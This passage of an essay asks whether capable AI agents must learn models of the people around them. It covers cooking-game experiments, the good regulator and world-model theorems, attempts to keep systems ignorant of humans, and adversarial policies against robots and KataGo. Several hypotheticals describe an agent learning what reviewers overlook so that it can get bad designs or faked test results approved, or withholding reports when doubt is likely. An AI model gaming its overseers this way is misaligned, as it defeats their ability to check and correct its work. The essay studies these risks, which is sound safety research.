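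Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained their own agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The partners came from six self-play agents, each saved early, midway and late in training. In games with 73 people, the agent scored higher than all five earlier methods, including Jha's, and they rated it the most adaptable. However, the agent was trained to predict the next state of the kitchen as well as to earn reward. That state depends partly on what the partner does, and the agent's performance fell when the researchers removed the prediction task.

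A classifier could identify from this agent's activations whether its partner came from early, middle or late training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The researchers also compared the agent's choices in the same kitchen situation with different partners. The agent tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, but with a less-trained partner it preferred the other pot, where it could complete at least one soup. Because the visible situation was the same, the difference must have come from the agent's memory, though that memory holds more than an estimate of the partner's skill. Like Mon-Williams and colleagues, the researchers did not edit the estimate.

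They then applied the same classifier to games with people. Participants whom it classed as "late-stage" partners reported the most experience with *Overcooked* on average. The relationship was loose and the experience was self-reported. The researchers describe what the agent represents as a broad level of skill, not a particular partner's intentions. Still, the agent had trained only with artificial partners, and the internal signal that tracked their skill also carried some information about the skill of human partners.

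## Do theorems show that a capable agent must model the agents around it?

The experiments with cooking games and the prisoner's dilemma show what particular networks learnt from particular training. A theorem could show that any capable agent must know something about the people around it, however its developers built it. The best-known candidate for such a theorem is more than fifty years old and comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

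### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied.

Suppose the system is a rock-paper-scissors player who always shows a move first. A regulator that answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock wins every round, so the entropy is zero. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always has one fixed response to each state of the system, as this one does. If a regulator used two responses that led to different outcomes in the same state, it could lower the entropy by favouring the one whose outcome was already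 more common. If both led to the same outcome, it would need only one of them.

The "model" in the title is only this list of responses, a very weak sense of the word. A regulator that lost every round would also have zero entropy in its outcomes, so it would count as an equally good model of the player. A bolted door would count as a model of every visitor because it keeps them all out with the same response. Conant and Ashby also concede that some of the best regulators are not models even in this sense, though they call these regulators unnecessarily complex.

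In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that the original good regulator paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He points out that its proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't need to infer it. If the regulator sees only partial evidence, the simplest optimal one acts as if it had first calculated the probability of each possible state, though it need not do that calculation internally.

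Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They prove that an observer can still always interpret a successful regulator as having a model of the system it regulates. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it does not show that anything inside the regulator represents that system.

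Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator sees some data, stores a summary, and only later learns which decision it faces. It must make the best possible decisions while storing as little information as it can. The possible decisions must be varied enough that, whenever two sets of data lead to different probabilities about the system, the best choice differs for at least one decision. Under these conditions, the summary carries exactly the same information as the probabilities.

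The chess players from the prediction example show why variety matters. A player who has made three best moves out of three is strong with probability 0.89, and one who has made two out of three with probability 0.57. Suppose the regulator can later buy a ticket that pays 1 if the player is strong. If the ticket always costs 0.50, the regulator should buy it for both players and can store the same information about each. If the price might also be 0.70, it should buy only the first player's ticket at that price, so it has to distinguish the two players. If any price is possible, it has to store the probability itself.

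These conditions are demanding, since trained networks rarely make the best possible decisions and need not discard information they do not use. Wentworth's result also does not specify how the summary encodes information, so the summary could contain the right information about a person without any part recognisable as a model of that person.

### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024) make a stronger case in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe an environment as a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each effect. Someone may change the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a certain value, and the agent learns what changed. The agent then observes some of the variables and makes a decision. If it decides well after every such change, its decisions determine an approximate causal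 model of everything that affects how well it does. The model is exact if the agent always makes the best decision. If the agent falls slightly short of that, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

Suppose an AI can submit a report to a reviewer or withhold it. Submitting earns 1 point if the reviewer trusts the AI's work and loses 1 if the reviewer doubts it, while withholding earns 0. The reviewer normally has doubts 20 per cent of the time, but with probability *q* a colleague gives a warning that always causes doubt. The chance of doubt is then *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which reaches 50 per cent when *q* is 0.375. A perfect agent therefore switches from submitting to withholding at that point, and anyone who sees where it switches can calculate the original 20 per cent.

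The same method works after the reviewer has seen a failed test. If that raises the chance of doubt to 80 per cent, the agent withholds the report unless a colleague is likely enough to reassure the reviewer. We can work out the 80 per cent from how likely that reassurance must be before the agent switches. The agent's decisions therefore encode how seeing a failure affects what the reviewer believes. This theorem comes closer than any of the others to showing that an agent must attribute mental states.

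But the example assumes that whoever drew the diagram included doubt as a variable, and that the agent receives a description of every change, such as "the reviewer may have had a warning". An agent that can use such descriptions already gets information about people from its input. The theorem also requires the agent to make good decisions after changes to any variable in the environment. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change might encode only part of the causal model.

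Richens and Everitt also exclude cases where the decision affects the result by changing the environment, as when the report itself makes the reviewer doubtful. They expected later work could remove this restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

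A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that face many goals in one unchanging environment. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. In this theorem, it means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

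They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent accepts goals made up of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1, it must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time where the best agent would succeed 50 per cent.

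Their proof extracts the probabilities by giving the agent a choice that works like a bet. Suppose a reviewer rejects a certain kind of report with probability 0.3. The agent must submit 100 such reports, and it succeeds if it first presses a left-hand button and then gets at most *k* rejections, or first presses a right-hand button and then gets more than *k*. The agent cannot change the chance of rejection, so it can only choose the button for the more likely result.

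| *k* | Chance of at most *k* rejections | Chance of more than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 98% | more than *k* |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | more than *k* |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | at most *k* |
| 40 | 99% | 1% | at most *k* |

A perfect agent switches buttons between *k* = 29 and *k* = 30. An observer who knows nothing about the reviewer can repeat the question for every *k*, find the switch, and estimate the chance of rejection as 30/100 without looking inside the agent.

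Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of a probability *p* is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Each of the 100 attempts takes two steps (returning to the right state and getting the result), and pressing the button adds one more, so *n* is 201. With *p* = 0.3, the largest possible error is about 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. This maximum shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an unreliable agent must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough.

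Rare events are an exception. Suppose an overseer switches the system off after one report in 1,000. The chance of no shutdown in 100 reports is about 90 per cent, so a perfect agent bets on "at most *k*" for every *k* from 0 upwards. An agent with no model of shutdowns would make the same bets. An agent could be very capable at goals of this length and still have no model of what its overseers seldom do.

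The theorem does not cover an agent that only has to bring about a result with its next action, because its choices don't usefully narrow down any of the probabilities. Suppose report A wins approval 60 per cent of the time and report B 50 per cent. The agent submits A, as it would if the figures were 90 and 10. This is little comfort to overseers, because the agent still picks whichever report they are most likely to approve, and a fitted response is enough for that.

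Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The researchers don't claim that an agent uses the recovered model to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that the causal theorem doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model.

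### Hidden opinions

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, so it does not fit people well, since an agent cannot see a reviewer's opinion. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents to act at random. For the result to hold, such agents must succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because one that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well and would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough for agents that do not randomise, because each goal needs to offer only two alternative sequences of steps.

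In his extension to hidden states, the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world. For example, "make the reviewer believe that the bridge is safe" is a goal about a hidden state, while "get the form signed" is a goal about an observation. Developers mostly train systems on results they can record, such as signatures, and for those goals the theorem does not show that the agent must encode the reviewer's opinion.

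The earlier theorems also assume that the agent is told which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops this assumption, so the agent has to infer its situation from experience and remember what it needs. This is closer to the situation of an agent meeting an unfamiliar reviewer, or of the cooks who had to work out how fast their partners were.

### When the other agents are learning too

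These theorems treat everyone except the agent as part of the environment. That is reasonable if the reviewer keeps rejecting 30 per cent of reports, but a real reviewer may become stricter after reading a bad report. The agent could treat the reviewer's strictness as part of the environment's state, but if the reviewer keeps learning, the rules for how that strictness changes may change too.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that calculating a best response requires an estimate of the other agents' policies, which is hard to get while they are all learning. The calculation does require that estimate, but training can produce a best response without one, as with the learner that always plays paper.

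A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) proposes adding an explicit model of other agents, because a simple predictive model treats the changes those agents cause as noise. This gives a reason to expect such models to be useful, but is far from proving that they are necessary.

*Look Back* (2026) gives an example in which an agent does not need to model the others. Many agents act at once, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. However, each agent does best by matching a value of its own, whatever the others choose. An ordinary world model has to predict everyone's contribution to the reward. The paper's alternative takes the others' contributions as already observed and estimates what a different action would have earned. It was easier to learn, even with many other agents.

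### From predicting responses to having a concept

If people are part of an environment that meets the assumptions, a sufficiently general agent must encode the probabilities of their responses. A developer could not keep such an agent ignorant of how people respond and still expect it to achieve long, varied goals that depend on those responses. The conclusion does not extend to narrow agents, because the proof recovers each probability from the agent's behavior on goals that involve it. It therefore does not show that an agent that is good only at goals about bridges must model reviewers.

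The theorems also do not show that the agent organizes these probabilities into a concept of people. Suppose 20 reviewers each judge 50 kinds of report. One agent might store 1,000 separate rejection rates. Another might store how strict each reviewer is and how weak each kind of report is, which takes only 70 numbers. If both sets of numbers give the same rates, the agents can behave identically, and no method that looks only at their choices in that environment can tell them apart. *Math for AI safety* raises the related, deeper question of whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into each other.

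In a fixed environment, the missing concept makes little difference, because knowing that "this kind of report gets rejected" is largely enough. A complete table of rejection rates would let an agent plan a series of reports that gets a dangerous bridge approved, even if nothing in the table marked the reviewers as people. An agent that met the 2025 theorem's assumptions could already do this about as well as any agent could, if the goal was within its depth, because those assumptions include competence at every such goal.

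The agents behave differently when the reviewers change. The table has no row for a new reviewer, whereas the agent with 70 numbers only has to estimate that person's strictness. If all the reviewers get a tool that detects faked test results, an agent with a general concept of people could work out what they will now notice. An agent with only the table would keep submitting the reports that used to pass until enough rejections had corrected it.

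## Can information about people be kept out of training?

Given these theorems, building a capable system that doesn't encode how people respond requires choosing goals and training data that don't involve people.

### Proposals for an ignorant system

One proposal limits what the system may think about. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, uses "genie" for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks set by its user. Its article *Behaviorist genie* describes one that may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such an AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and the article counts the restriction among the few that might make an AI safer without making it useless.

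To obey the restriction, the genie must reliably detect when it is modelling a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected. For a system that designs bridges, this could include the traffic, the price of steel and the wear on the steps, since people have affected almost everything an engineer works with. The article also proposes that the genie avoid modelling distant alien civilizations. This should be easier because nobody has seen any aliens, so leaving them out should not disturb the rest of the system's model of the world.

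The genie detects these cases itself in one version of the design, while in another, human monitors must approve each new subject before the genie may model it. Arbital points out that the monitors would have to be very vigilant if the genie tried to open a new human-modelling subject every second. An unsigned commenter below the article doubts that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness, and adds that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway.

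In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a different approach, which he called "STEM AI". The AI would train only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would inspect its internal workings for signs that it was modeling anything else. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training an AI in virtual worlds generated by a program. They thought such an AI would be much less likely to model humans than one trained on text and video made by people.

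AlphaZero, the self-play program for chess, shogi and Go, shows how much this kind of training can achieve. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, needs laboratory data, but how a protein folds doesn't depend on who studies it. In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah cited AlphaFold as an example of superhuman scientific work without human models. But he would have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general this way, because he thought an AI could learn reasoning much more easily from people.

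AlphaZero and AlphaFold each solve one kind of problem, and people chose the problem, the form of the answer and the way to score it. Neither can read about an unfamiliar engineering problem and work out what would count as a solution. Language models can often do this, but they learnt from text that people wrote. So there is good evidence that a system can become superhuman at a narrow task with almost no information about people, but little evidence that it could become a general scientist or engineer that way.

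### How information gets in

Leakage is information about people that reaches a learner through data or tasks that do not mention them. An engineering archive contains plenty of it. Stair heights carry some information about human leg length, and the safety margins in bridge designs carry some about how far engineers trust their own calculations. AlphaFold's training data also reflect which proteins scientists chose to study. Kumar and Garrabrant cite work by Shah and others on inferring people's preferences from the state of the world they live in.

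Test questions can carry information about the people who wrote them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a multiple-choice test on biology relevant to biological weapons, with four answers to each question. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, whereas random guessing would score about 25. Perhaps the writers added detail to make the right answers precise. A learner rewarded for correct answers could therefore learn about a habit of the writers, even though the questions were about viruses and laboratory methods. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues also used a harder version, without the questions that three other language models could answer from the choices alone.

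A learner that always picks the longest answer on a multiple-choice test has only learned a response that fits its training questions, without modeling the people who wrote them. But if it trained on questions by many writers, some of whom made the right answer shorter, it would do better by working out who wrote each question.

Feedback carries the judge's habits even more directly. For example, labellers who preferred accurate summaries ended up rewarding copied sentences. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some training methods could replace the human judge with a purely algorithmic one. A program can test whether a simulated bridge stands up without relying on anyone's preferences. But a person still has to write the program, and if they forget about crosswinds, the learner can find designs that only work in still air.

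### Bits about what people want

One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that a useful system cannot avoid learning about people, because telling it what to do already gives it information about them. Suppose a transit design comes down to 20 yes-or-no choices, which makes 2²⁰ possible designs, or just over a million. Telling the system which one the city wants takes 20 bits of information, since each bit halves the number of designs left.

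The commenter applied this to all the behaviours and goals an AI could have, arguing that the most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what humans want. To do this well, a system must understand humans well, even if its model of them is only implicit. The commenter thought that developers could probably build systems with less of this information, but would lose out to competitors with more useful ones unless global coordination was very strong or a single developer was far ahead. Even that developer would need an AI that could help carry out a plan without considering how society would react.

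AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. The rules of Go and the reward for winning take little information to specify, yet playing well takes great skill. The argument is stronger for a transit network, whose future users have many wishes that nobody has written down.

Information about people may also differ in kind. From "This bridge must carry 40 tonnes", a system can learn something that people want, but almost nothing about which errors a reviewer will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant were most worried about the second kind. Developers who can state their requirements directly can supply some of the first kind without much of the second. Training on approval supplies both, because each verdict depends on what the reviewer wants and what the reviewer notices.

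### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI as a way to make it honest. A system rewarded for answers that people judge to be correct could learn either to answer honestly or to predict what a person would say. Both strategies give the same answers when people are right, but prediction earns more reward when people are mistaken. If the system knew nothing about people, predicting their answers might be too hard for it, and it might answer honestly instead.

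In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) concluded that hiding this information is probably not a good solution. He thought the environment would inevitably leak some of it, because the objects people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A system that predicts people's answers can use this information, but an honest one may have no use for it, so training might produce something between the two. Christiano thought moderate leakage might be harmless, but it would make him "quite uncomfortable".

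The training answers also contain information about the people who gave them. Suppose a bridge has a crack that does not show in the inspection photographs, and people judge the bridge from the photographs alone. A system that knows about the crack could learn from their answers to report only what the photographs show, and so to translate its own picture of the world into theirs. Christiano saw no way to prevent this by hiding other information about people, because answering questions is the task.

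Christiano's broadest objection was that the method relies on "security through obscurity". Its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that is getting better at working things out. The developers would have to find every leak in advance, and a data set that hid those facts from one system might reveal them to the next. But he conceded that hiding information defeats some of his arguments for why honest answering is hard to train, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

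Developers would also need to check that the system had not learnt the secret. A comment below Christiano's post describes the usual method, in which a second network, the adversary, tries to extract the secret from the system's internal states, and developers train the system until the adversary fails. This can work for a chess player's skill, because skill varies from game to game. If half the players are strong, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a given player is strong. An adversary that is right 90 per cent of the time reduces this to at most 0.47 bits, so the internal states must carry at least 0.53 bits about the player's skill.

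General facts about people are the same in every training run. For example, people tend to look for things where they left them. The adversary has no uncertainty to reduce about such a fact, so the same calculation gives zero bits whether or not the system has learnt it. To measure properly what the system has learnt, developers would have to repeat the training in worlds where people behaved differently.

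Researchers could instead train the adversary to answer questions about people, but it might learn the answers itself rather than extract them from the system. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power could prevent this, but the system might then contain the answers in a form the adversary can't extract.

### Removing a subject from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran a large test of whether filtering can keep a language model ignorant of something, though they did not try to remove the concept of people. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before training some of the models, they removed documents from which the models might learn about biological weapons.

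The filter used key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A training document was suspect if it contained at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter removed every suspect document, 8.42 per cent of the main training set and 9.36 per cent of a smaller set used at the end of training. In a milder version, a trained classifier reviewed the suspect documents in the smaller set and removed 4.96 per cent of that set. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

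The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On a version of the biology test that did not let them compare the possible answers, they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to about 300 million tokens of it. The models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a trained model's processing of dangerous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid its protection but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

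This is good evidence that filtering can produce real ignorance, not just reluctance to answer. But 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not a very large amount. An AI that works with people for years could receive much more information about them.

The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered well if the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper. An AI ignorant of its overseers would be in a similar position when it received their comments on its work. It might not be able to use the comments as well as the filtered models used the summaries, because those models already understood general biology and lacked only particular facts.

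O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. They also tested another group's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to retrain. Filtering probably can't remove a general concept of people, because that concept doesn't depend on a small set of documents. A list of biology terms flagged about one document in twelve, but a list that included "want", "said" and "forgot" would flag most of what people write.

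Filtering looks more promising for particular facts about the overseers. A developer could leave out documents about how it audits its models, who the auditors are and what they have missed. The system would still understand people, but it would know less about its overseers, at least until it started working with them.

### Working out a fact that nobody stated

Removing every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not keep a model from learning it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained language models on documents that implied a fact without stating it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and an unknown place with a name such as "City 50337". One training example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which puts the place on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second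 city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and the distance from a third city shows which point is right.

The unknown place was Paris, one of five that Treutlein and colleagues used, with 5,045 training examples for each. They chose known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the models could not get the answer from a nearby city. They then asked the trained models about the places without showing them any of the distances. The models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also often tell a typical food of the city's country from foods of neighbouring countries.

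In another task, models had to estimate how often a coin came up heads from individual tosses. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance with 90 per cent confidence. The researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on from the probability each model gave to the 80 per cent answer. But the models' own answers were not very accurate, and the models did poorly on a harder task that involved identifying a hidden pair of functions.

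This suggests that a developer could remove every description of a reviewer from the training data and still leave enough rejected reports for a model to infer what the reviewer dislikes. However, GPT-3.5 had already learnt about Paris, including its location and food, before the experiment, and only had to connect the new name to that information. A system that had never learnt about people would have no existing concept of a person to use in this way. The coin task is closer to that situation, but a person is much more complicated than a coin's bias, which is a single number.

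Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences of this kind in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 had already done better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two.

### Traits passed on through numbers

Some leakage may be impossible to find by reading the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass a preference to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. After they trained a "student" model on these sequences, it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

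In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment to find out when it works. They generated 10,000 examples for each data set and kept only those made up of three-digit numbers and separators. Most of their experiments used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" of this addition limits how complex the change can be.

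When the preference was for wolves, the effect was strongest at a middle LoRA rank. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. A trained student with the standard opening instruction, which gives its name as Qwen, mentioned them in 1.0 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

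It also depended on the opening instruction. At rank 32, students mentioned wolves this often:

| Name in the instruction during training | Name in the instruction during testing | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | no instruction | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |
| no instruction | no instruction | 16.0% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of the training method. The evidence supports this well for the open models they studied, which also included Gemma 3, where the effect appeared, and Llama 3.1, where it did not. The conclusion is less certain for OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not publish the details of how it trains them for customers.

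The effect matters for an ignorant AI if developers use a language model to write its puzzles or generate its virtual worlds. They could remove every mention of people and still not know what else the data carried. But the student models in these experiments already had concepts of cats and wolves, and training only changed how often they mentioned these animals. Making a model favour a concept it already has is much easier than giving it a new one, so the experiments are weak evidence that a concept of people could pass through lists of numbers.

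### The case for partial ignorance

Given these problems, keeping a general system completely ignorant of people seems unrealistic, but defenders of the approach may not need to go that far. Another commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay suspected that almost every practical concept is implicitly human, except perhaps quantum field theory. A defender replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that a definition of "human-independent" that allows only fundamental physics is the wrong one.

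Partial ignorance could help. In the invented transit example, an approved design was good 90 per cent of the time if the system knew nothing about its judges, and 60 per cent if it had learnt what they overlook. Suppose leakage teaches the system just enough about the judges to get 30 per cent of its bad designs approved. The same calculation then gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, halfway between the two earlier figures.

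Other safety measures can also make up for some of the gaps. In a further comment, the commenter imagined three measures, each with a 60 per cent chance of preventing an accident on its own. The chance that at least one works is about 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but only 60 per cent if they always fail together. The commenter used this to argue for measures that do not rely on learning human values, since they might work when value learning fails. Keeping a system partly ignorant of people could be valuable for the same reason.

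Shah doubted that developers could succeed with very little human modelling, but still thought it worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. That seems sensible even if a physics system picks up something about people, because physics work does less to develop that knowledge.

But a system that is only partly ignorant of people could be harder to inspect. A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay warned that a strong push to reduce human modelling might produce systems that model humans less, but mostly in implicit ways that are hard to understand. This is a serious problem for Garrabrant's version of the case, which depends on inspectors being able to tell whether a system is thinking about people at all. If a system had only a few scattered habits fitted to the people judging it, those habits would probably be harder to find than a full model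 of the judges, and some could still get a bad design approved.

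## How can a learner beat an opponent it has no concept of?

A learner can pick up habits that fit one opponent just by playing it many times. An adversarial policy is an extreme case because it is trained only to defeat a single fixed opponent by provoking errors, and it need not play well in general.

### Turning an opponent into part of the environment

The researcher first freezes the opponent, so that its weights stop changing. Its behaviour then follows from the situation in front of it, much as a ball's path follows from the kick. For the attacker, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s*′ is

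*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ π(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*).

Here π(*b* | *s*) is the probability that the opponent chooses action *b*, *T* is the probability that the two actions together lead to *s*′, and the sum is over all the opponent's possible actions. The left-hand side has no separate term for the opponent, so the two-player game has become a one-player problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle this problem even if the attacker knows neither π nor *T*.

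Suppose a frozen robot goalkeeper tends to topple over if the kicker hops twice before shooting. An untrained kicker happens to hop twice in 1 per cent of its attempts. It scores on 90 per cent of those attempts and 20 per cent of the rest, so its overall rate is 20.7 per cent. Hopping twice scores far more often than this average, so the training algorithm makes it more likely. Eventually the kicker hops twice every time and scores 90 per cent, without any concept of the goalkeeper's balance. But if an untrained kicker hopped twice only once in ten million attempts, it would probably never learn to exploit the weakness.

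### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tried this on simulated robots that play simple sports. The victims had learnt by self-play over at least 680 million time steps, and each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3 per cent as many. The attacker could see the victim's joint positions but not its weights or activations. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

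In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time without standing up. It collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's position in the runner's input at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the blocker won.

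| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it weaker against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial blocker. So the adversarial blocker had been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Against this opponent, the runner did worse with more information, which would never happen to an ideal decision-maker.

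Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games, so a strange opponent was not enough to make the runner lose. Training had found particular positions that disrupted it. These positions also produced activations in its network quite unlike those in normal play.

The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The attacker learnt to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The method also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker with fewer joints has fewer ways to confuse its victim.

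Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

### Provoking blunders in Go

These robots were not very good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, try to enclose territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

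The researchers' first attacker exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It secured one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won. But the scattered stones stopped that area from counting under the scoring rules the researchers had set, which KataGo had trained on. The attacker then passed too and won. It beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

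When the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost every game. They repeated the training against the modified program and got a second attacker with a very different method. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. Then it slowly surrounds the ring from outside, a danger that a person who had played for a few months might see in time. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until the move before.

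KataGo normally searches through possible continuations before it moves, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above 128 visits. The second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker used about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

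Neither attacker was any good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both of them. The second attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, which ranked it as a beginner.

The learner did better against other strong programs than a beginner would. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on the team then studied records of the learner's games and learnt to build the ring himself. With no help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that another person ran online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally a hopeless handicap.

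### A copy of the opponent inside the attack

The KataGo result looks like a perfect case of winning in ignorance, but the attacker had a great deal of help. It plans by searching ahead, and for each of its own possible moves it needs to know how KataGo would reply. Wang and colleagues supplied the reply by running KataGo's own network on the imagined position. They describe this as "a perfect model of the victim" when KataGo plays without search. (To save computing, the basic version leaves out a step in which KataGo averages its output over rotated boards.)

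That makes KataGo's network an explicit agent model inside the attack, and about as accurate as such a model can be. The Go attacker also did not learn from wins and losses alone. It was trained on KataGo's extra learning targets, one of which is the opponent's next move. Wang and colleagues credit these targets with helping the attacker learn from games it lost.

The accuracy of the simulation sometimes mattered a lot. Against KataGo with eight visits, the passing attacker won about 15 per cent of games when it simulated KataGo without search, and 88 per cent when it simulated the search as well. The ring attacker lost some games because its simulation wrongly predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so the attacker did not hurry to capture it.

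But the simulation often didn't need to be accurate. The ring attacker beat KataGo at ten million visits while simulating a version of KataGo that did no search. It also beat Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo while simulating KataGo instead of them.

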